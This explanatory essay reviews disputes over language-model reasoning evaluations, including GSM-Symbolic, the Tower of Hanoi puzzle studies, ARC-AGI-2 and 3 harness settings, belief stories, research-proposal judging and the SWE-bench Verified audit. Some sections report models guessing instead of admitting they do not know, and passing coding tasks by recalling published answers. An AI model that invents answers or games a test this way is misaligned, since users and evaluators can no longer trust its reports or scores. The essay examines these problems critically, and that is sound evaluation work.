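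Their results support this much better for some models than for others. They wrote that all the models did worse on the variants, but o1-mini and two versions of Llama 3 8B did slightly or considerably better, and GPT-4o's score barely changed. Longer problems are harder for any solver, so lower scores on them are weak evidence of imitation. o1-preview did about as well on problems with two extra clauses as on the originals. Adding irrelevant clauses was the only change that greatly lowered every strong model's score.

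### Chance and larger numbers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that chance could explain much of the variation between sets of variants. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on different sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 questions. For models that scored around 80%, Mirzadeh and colleagues had found a standard deviation of about 3. The scores varied less than this calculation predicts, probably because some problems are consistently easy or hard for a given model.

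The score on the 100 original problems is also uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the variants, 82.1%, falls within that range.

The variants may also have been harder. The fuller text of the criticism, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024), notes that the template for the toy problem could not produce the original question. The template allowed totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, but the original total was 62 and the original answer was 14 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. However, the same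 change made a difference of less than one point for Llama 3 8B, and the estimate covers only one template.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that an ideal reasoner always solves the problems it understands and never solves the others, rather than having an 80% chance of solving each one. They compared this to a pupil who takes a test with ten grade-school questions and ten high-school questions and always gets exactly the first ten right. They found that Gemma2-9b didn't always solve problems it had solved in their original form when only the names had changed.

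That is good evidence of inconsistency, because changing a name doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But it supports a different claim from the one about falling scores, and the standard is so strict that a solver who understood every problem but occasionally misread a number would fail it. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes too. They believe this happens very rarely on such easy questions, but they give no measurements of how often.

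They also checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b wrote out and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On problems with four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the reported drop was about 8. For this model at least, arithmetic errors explain only part of the decline.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the original problems and their variants on 20 of the 25 models. They estimated whether changing the names and numbers changed the odds of a correct answer, using a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows each of the 100 problems to have its own difficulty. Allowing for difficulty matters because 50 variants of one hard problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. They repeated the estimate on 2,000 random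 selections of the problems to see how much it depended on which ones they used.

The drop was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models, meaning a drop that large would be unlikely if the variants were no harder. But testing 20 models makes it more likely that at least one drop will appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

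Nineteen of the other 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average score across the 20 fell by about 5 points. If the variants made no difference, about half of the scores should have risen. The models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but such a lopsided pattern still suggests a small general decline. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of 5 points in a single model can easily fall short of significance, so a nonsignificant result does not show that a model did equally well on both sets.

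The rerun also casts doubt on some of Apple's figures. For five models, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same average and standard deviation on the variants for the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions. They may have entered one version's result twice. The largest drop they reported, from 50.0% to 25.6% for the basic version of Gemma-7b, was only 0.3 points in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues warn that the models available for download may have changed since the first study.

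They confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differed between the two sets by as much as 12 percentage points. To test the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that each extra digit adds about 1, and included the total in their analysis. Four of the eight significant drops were then no longer significant.

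Długosz and colleagues then prompted the eight models to write a short program instead of a worked answer, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Almost all the significant drops disappeared. With one such prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the variants. This suggests that phi-2 could usually tell what to calculate but made mistakes in the calculations, even though the researchers' measure of number size had not accounted for its drop.

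For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. That would fit the results of GSM1k, the newly written test on which several families of smaller models also lost a few points. However, the researchers reached this explanation by elimination, and they acknowledge that the two models may instead have been very sensitive to prompt format.

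Their results undermine the claim that small changes reveal a general inability to reason, but are consistent with a modest decline that has several causes. They cover only models with up to 27 billion parameters, none of them the newest, and exclude the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

### Irrelevant clauses and ambiguous ones

A solver told that five kiwis are small might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. School problems rarely include useless facts, so assuming that every number matters usually works. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models had learned this assumption from their training data, and took it as a sign that the models turned phrases into operations without understanding them. Another interpretation is that the models understood the problem but guessed wrong about what the questioner wanted.

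Some errors are harder to excuse than others. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, because the stated prices are this year's, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity. They gave Llama 3 8B and a Phi-3 model eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the models had only been unsure what to do with the extra fact, the examples should have helped. This is good evidence of a real weakness in those two small models, but it doesn't show why GPT-4o or o1-preview failed.

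*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters used Claude Opus to write new clauses in the same style, which gave them 945 usable questions. They then used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the number of points.

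On the full set, the models' scores fell by about as much as in Apple's experiment. On the 117 accepted questions, they fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. With so few questions, the test could have missed a drop of several points, but it would have detected a drop of 30 points.

Newer training can't explain why GPT-4o did so much better, because the experimenters used the August 2024 version, which was current when Apple's paper came out. GPT-4o could ignore an extra fact that clearly had no bearing on the answer, such as "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls".

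However, if GPT-5.5 tends to treat the same clauses as relevant as the models under test do, the filtering will have removed the questions that would have misled them. Opus, as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drops remained indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human judgements would be a better check than another language model's. The accepted clauses may also be more obviously irrelevant than the one about the small kiwis.

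In 2024, the wording of Apple's questions caused large failures in models that otherwise did very well. The later test shows that GPT-4o and the two Claude models can ignore clearly irrelevant facts. It does not show how often a careful person would subtract the kiwis, and without that figure it is hard to say how much the failures count against a model's ability to reason.

### Puzzles that grow

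Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned from school problems to puzzles, because an experimenter can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with n disks stacked by size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

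To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the others have to move again to end up on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then:

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The procedure stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

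In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Of the remaining two puzzles, one involves swapping rows of red and blue checkers and the other involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also tested versions of DeepSeek and Claude that answer without reasoning at length. An answer with even one illegal move was marked wrong. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every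 time, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more tokens on reasoning, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to use fewer, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and least clear in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use extra computation, and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

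The paper quickly attracted press coverage, including a Guardian piece by Gary Marcus headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". But children usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with real disks and can see where each one is. The models had to keep track of the disks while writing out a list of moves.

### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

A few days later, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). He is the only named author, but according to a note in the paper, Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but removed its name because the paper's host site does not allow AI authors.

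The reply's most damaging criticism concerned River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which mathematicians had already shown to have no solution. They gave the models a zero for failing to solve them. Lawsen adds that the models correctly recognized that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no examples of answers in which they did so.

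He also blamed an auxiliary factor, the output limit, which long lists of moves can exceed. In one quoted answer to the Tower of Hanoi, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". On this view, a grader who sees an incomplete list can't tell whether the model was unable to finish or chose not to.

This argument rested on a mistake in the first version of the reply, which assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step and would therefore run out of tokens at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. The text also gave 5 tokens per move, while the formulas used 10. After the corrections, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well below 12 disks, and suggests that the models misestimate how much output space they have. The reference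 list still gives Shojaee and colleagues' paper the identification number of a paper about DeepSeek-R1.

Lawsen's other calculation concerns the strict grading. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p, the chance that an answer of T tokens is entirely correct is p^T. For 10,000 tokens, this is just under 37% if p = 0.9999 and less than 0.005% if p = 0.999. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Lawsen presents it as a warning about grading and rejects others' use of it as proof of a fundamental limit.

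The table applies the first of these error rates to the Tower of Hanoi, with 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no error if p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

At that rate, a model would usually still solve the puzzle with eight disks. A higher but constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time makes a wrong move about once in 600, and with the same error rate it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. A sudden collapse means the model makes more errors per move as the puzzle grows, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

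Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but does not give the number of attempts and calls the test preliminary. The standard program for this puzzle is only a few lines long and probably appears many times in the models' training data. Writing it therefore shows that the models know the method, but is only weak evidence that they could have worked it out or could carry it out step by step.

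### Apple's answer

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that neither change affected their main results, because the models had usually failed on smaller puzzles. In River Crossing, the models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude typically made its first mistake at about the fourth move.

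Their best evidence that output limits didn't cause the failures is where the first wrong move occurs. With eight disks, it usually came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, when the models still had plenty of room for more output. A model that stops early to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, whereas these lists contained illegal moves. The models may still have made early mistakes because they expected a long answer and thought less carefully. An experimenter could check this by making them reason for longer.

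Critics had also blamed the randomness in how models choose tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this off for DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse. With eight disks it failed every time, whereas it succeeded 18.2% of the time when it chose tokens in the normal way. Random choice therefore didn't cause the collapse, but other kinds of slip might have, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick the wrong one.

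Shojaee and colleagues had been especially surprised that giving the models an algorithm did not help, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. Critics replied that the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it added nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the checkers puzzle and got the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, which tells the solver to try each legal move and back up from dead ends. The solver must still do most of the work of finding a solution. Neither test clearly shows that the models can't follow a prescribed series of steps.

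Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use programs. They compared this to an exam that makes students integrate by hand to test whether they understand the method. The comparison is reasonable if the question is whether a model can carry out the steps itself. But a student who integrates correctly by hand for 40 lines and then drops a minus sign has shown a good deal of understanding, and would get no credit under their grading.

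### The replication

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues in Madrid tested both sides' explanations on another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reports ten trials of each puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short enough that an output limit could not cause a failure, but Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

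This is strong evidence that output limits do not fully explain the collapse. However, splitting the task into short requests may have created a new difficulty, because the model had to resume mid-solution each time without its earlier reasoning. The results were even worse when the researchers had two copies of the model take turns, with trouble starting at just four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, so their problem was following a plan rather than obeying the rules.

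River Crossing turned out very differently. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini could solve even the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than it sounds, because one pair can take each of the others across in turn, repeating the same two crossings until everyone is over, for a total of 197 crossings. The hardest version had only five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to avoid a forbidden combination.

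Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for its puzzle with three pairs. The early failures that Shojaee and colleagues reported may therefore be real for the models they tested, but do not reveal a limit shared by all reasoning models. The failures on six or more pairs are useless for judging any model's ability, because success was impossible.

Comparing the two puzzles helps show what made the Tower of Hanoi difficult for Gemini. The model could write almost 200 correct crossings when the pattern was simple, so length alone did not make it fail. Eight disks take only somewhat more moves, but the solver has to keep track of which disk is on which peg and how far the plan has advanced. Gemini's failures would be likely whether it understood the method and lost its place or had learned typical sequences of moves without the plan behind them.

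The replication also found that the model used fewer tokens on puzzles it could not solve. Part of the drop in the total occurred because the researchers ended each trial at the first mistake, but the average per request fell too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model implicitly recognizes when a puzzle is too hard for it. Giving up would explain the pattern that Shojaee and colleagues attributed to a fundamental limit, and a person faced with a thousand moves might give up too.

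## Which documented failures lasted

Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse on larger puzzles as a sign of a fundamental limit. If the failure is inherent to language models, later ones should fail in the same way, but it can disappear within months if it was caused by one model's training or the test conditions.

Anyone can support either view by picking cases. A fairer comparison uses only failures that were scored on a defined task and for which newer models have scores on the same kind of task. Five well-known failures meet that condition: those on the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 puzzle sets, altered stories about belief, questions that a model can't answer, and judgements of research proposals. This selection is also biased, because people retest the failures that attract attention and developers probably work hardest on those. Failures in general may therefore fade less often than these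 five did.

### New visual puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 as a harder successor to François Chollet's original ARC puzzles. The format is the same, but the rules the solver must work out now involve several steps. Every puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 had scored 75.7% on the original puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

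The failure did not last. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, still put language models below 20% and interpreted failures on tasks people find easy as a sign of "reliance on surface features". Its figure was out of date, the problem Bowman had described in 2021.

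o3's low score was also weaker evidence about general ability than it seemed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a specialised network with only 7 million parameters that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice as much as o3. Nobody would conclude that this network reasoned better than o3 in general.

High scores have the same weakness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 contest. If a model that small can do that well, specialised practice must help a lot on these puzzles.

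The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the leading models have had such practice. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A private test would then contain few surprises even if none of its puzzles had leaked. The foundation's evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice or that anyone had arranged the practice on purpose.

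### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The private games differ from the 25 published ones so that practice on those helps less.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is roughly:

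(*h* ÷ *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed most of the opening levels or needed far more actions than a person.

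The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three patterns of reasoning errors behind their scores of less than 1%. When OpenAI looked at runs by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still read brief notes it had written. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

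OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized old material instead of deleting it. Scores on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing results for both setups.

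| Model | Date (2026) | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | Private | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Published | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Private | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2's score on the standard setup comes from Faisal, who also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did better on that setup, with 81.2%.

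Both the model and the harness contributed a lot to GPT-6's 99.9%, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates a fair point. With the standard setup alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and a similar adaptation had brought GPT-5.6 to only 38.3% on easier games.

### Obstacle or help?

The adapted setup is a reason to discount the earlier failures only if it removed an obstacle without supplying the ability being tested. It meets that condition if the test is of working out unfamiliar games, because it gives the model no strategies or information about the games. It only gives back the model's own earlier thoughts, which a human player remembers without trying.

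Other harnesses give the model more help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the published games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. A strategy that works on one game but is useless on another probably owes much to the people who designed it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an openly available model, without training on the test games. The system makes the model test guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and record which guesses it has ruled out. This gives the model a sensible way to explore a game, and exploration is one of the abilities ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

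Memory is a harder case. In a preview of the test, Chollet and colleagues had listed it among the abilities the test would require. The standard setup leaves the model to decide which notes to keep, and ARC Prize believes a future human-level system should manage under those conditions. On that view, the missing 29.7 points reflect a real weakness in how GPT-6.2 copes when it has to rely on its own notes, as a person with amnesia might. They don't show that it can't learn the games, since it learned all of them when it could remember its earlier thinking.

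The foundation had also expected models to need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Belief stories since 2023

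GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's altered stories in 2023, and later results were mixed. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviewed the research that followed. GPT-4 had solved 75% of Kosinski's stories, about as many as six-year-olds, and had matched or beaten adults in other experiments. But several groups had confirmed that models that passed the standard stories failed altered ones.

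Hu and colleagues think that favourable studies often test whether a model gives the same answers as people, while unfavourable ones test whether it reaches them in the same way. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass a test of self-recognition if they see a red dot in a mirror and touch their own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, and the robot passes without recognizing anything.

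They also doubt some of the failures. Besides reasoning about beliefs, an altered story can require general reasoning, such as working out what follows from a container being made of glass, and a wrong answer may come from a failure there. This is a notable concession because Ullman wrote the best-known altered stories.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a more controlled test of 17 openly available models. The test used 12 stories like the one about John's cat, each in 16 versions. In half the versions, the character who put the object away is absent when someone else moves it, and so has a false belief about where it is. In the other half, that character sees the move and has a true belief.

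The true-belief versions matter because a model that always named the original place would pass every false-belief version and fail every true-belief one. Larger models did much better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. A study of false beliefs alone would have shown the failure fading, even though part of the improvement came from a stronger tendency to give the usual answer to such stories. Ullman had suspected a similar tendency in GPT-3.5.

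Much of the trouble came from the word "thinks". The models did better on false beliefs when the question used the phrase "thinks the book is in the" about a character than when it used "goes to get the book from the", but the effect was reversed on true beliefs. In ordinary English, "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone, and research on people has found a similar effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore say that the pattern may interfere with genuine reasoning about beliefs and does not necessarily mean the models lack it.

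Additional training to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", but training for reasoning strengthened it. The researchers measured the probability of each answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning first, and they did not test the leading commercial models. Their results show that many models after GPT-3.5 still had the weakness, but not whether GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 has it.

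### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Language models have long invented answers to questions they can't answer, and some of the best still do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed instead of saying it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

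These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall. Suppose one model can't answer 100 questions out of 1,000 and guesses on 59% of them, while another can't answer 500 and guesses on 11%. The first gives 59 wrong answers and the second gives 55.

A rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are bound to guess. The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, since training that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards guessing. Progress elsewhere doesn't remove the habit, because the model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 guessed most. An evaluator could test whether GPT-6.2 can't tell when it doesn't know an answer or just doesn't say so, by telling it that wrong answers lose points. If the rate fell sharply and the number of correct answers stayed about the same, the model could already tell when it didn't know.

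### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

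With only 92 pairs, these scores are rough. A model that picked at random would match at least 55 of the labels about 4% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The 60% score may therefore have been partly luck, and the lower scores in November are not good evidence that models got worse. The gap between models and people is less likely to be due to chance, because a model that truly agreed with the experts 77% of the time would almost never match as few as 55 labels.

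Chollet and colleagues offer a reason why this failure might last longer than the others. They argue that AI can reliably take over tasks where the training data covers enough of the subject and every answer can be checked. A program can check a finished grid or a won game, but no comparable check exists for a research proposal, whose value may become clear only years later. Even the experts' labels are opinions. This account explains guessing less well, because developers can easily check factual answers in training. Guessing may instead persist because of what developers choose to reward.

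### Why a failure disappears

When a new model passes a test that an old one failed, there are three main explanations. The new model may be better in general. Its developer may have trained it on the published failure or on close imitations of it. Or the old model may have had the ability and failed for some other reason.

Hu and colleagues call the second possibility "training away". Companies can keep adding newly published test questions to a model's training, which makes the model look more sophisticated without changing how it works. Gelman, in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, expects companies to do more than that. He distinguishes a patch, which stops a chatbot from getting one famous puzzle wrong, from a more general improvement that brings it closer to understanding. One of his readers added that the two are hard to separate in practice, because any retraining meant to fix one answer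 also changes the model's answers to other questions.

The explanations predict different results on tests that the developer has not used.

| Explanation | New variants of the problem | The old model without the suspected obstacle | Other tasks that need the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advance | New model passes | Still fails | New model improves |
| Training on the published failure | New model does worse than on the published version | Still fails | Little change |
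| The failure wasn't about competence | New model passes | Passes | Old model already did well |

The ARC-AGI-3 results seem to have more than one explanation. GPT-5.6 improved greatly once it could keep its reasoning, so part of its failure didn't come from an inability to learn the games. Keeping the reasoning can't explain GPT-6's much higher score on the standard setup, which still deleted it. Training on the 25 published games is also an unlikely explanation, because the private games were designed to differ from them. Training on thousands of invented games is still a possible explanation. To rule it out, outsiders would need to see the training data or test the model on unfamiliar games in a different format.

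For ARC-AGI-2, practice on similar puzzles probably contributed more. ARC Prize lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. A model can evidently get good at the puzzles without being able to learn the games, though the two tests also require somewhat different skills.

Someone who thinks failures reveal a system's nature could reply that GPT-6 is a different kind of system from its predecessors. Marcus came close to this argument in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepted that Astra appeared to be "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated because it writes out symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. He had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and regretted that people outside OpenAI knew so little about how Astra works. The reply may be right,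 but it narrows the original claim. If a limit disappears with a company's next model, it was a limit of the earlier models, and people who called it a limit of language models in general were wrong.

Enthusiasts' claims need the same care with dates. Gelman contrasts hype about AI, which often comes true a year or so later, with the promises of the hyperloop and the blood-testing company Theranos, which never did. The claim in March 2026 that the leading models could learn unfamiliar games as well as people can was wrong by the only measurements available, and GPT-6's success in September doesn't change that. But a low score doesn't always show what a model could do at the time. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and a claim that it could learn new games nearly as well as an average person would have sounded absurd. With its memory intact, it scored 38.3% on the published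 games, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

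## Checking successes and failures by the same standard

GPT-5.6's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games came partly from the software that ran the test. Test questions can also be unsolvable, ambiguous or wrongly graded, and these flaws can make a capable model fail or let an incapable one pass. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used programming tests and found many flawed questions in both.

### SWE-bench Verified

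Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes, which come from the project's own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

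By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

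In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model could do the task correctly and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that were left out of the description. One description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, so models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

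The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the test. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have had little room to improve. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence that the models had reached a limit.

Some passes were also suspicious, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's published release notes. OpenAI gives the model's reasoning for only this task, so recall probably explains the other 30 passes, but this is not established.

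OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

### Correcting a score

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 that are flawed. Its corrected score depends on which results the auditor throws out.

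| Tasks removed | Passes | Tasks left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Only the 51 flawed tasks it failed | 400 | 449 | 89% |
| Only the 31 flawed tasks it passed | 369 | 469 | 79% |
| All 82 flawed tasks | 369 | 418 | 88% |

Removing all 82 is the only consistent choice, because a task too flawed to measure ability is uninformative whether the model passes or fails it. The calculation assumes that all 31 surprising passes were on the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI does not say. It also assumes that the other 418 tasks are sound and that the model did not pass any of them by recalling the answers.

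That last assumption is doubtful. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that when researchers excluded contaminated tasks, the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten lost over 20%. An 11.8% loss would lower the example model's score from 88% to about 78%.

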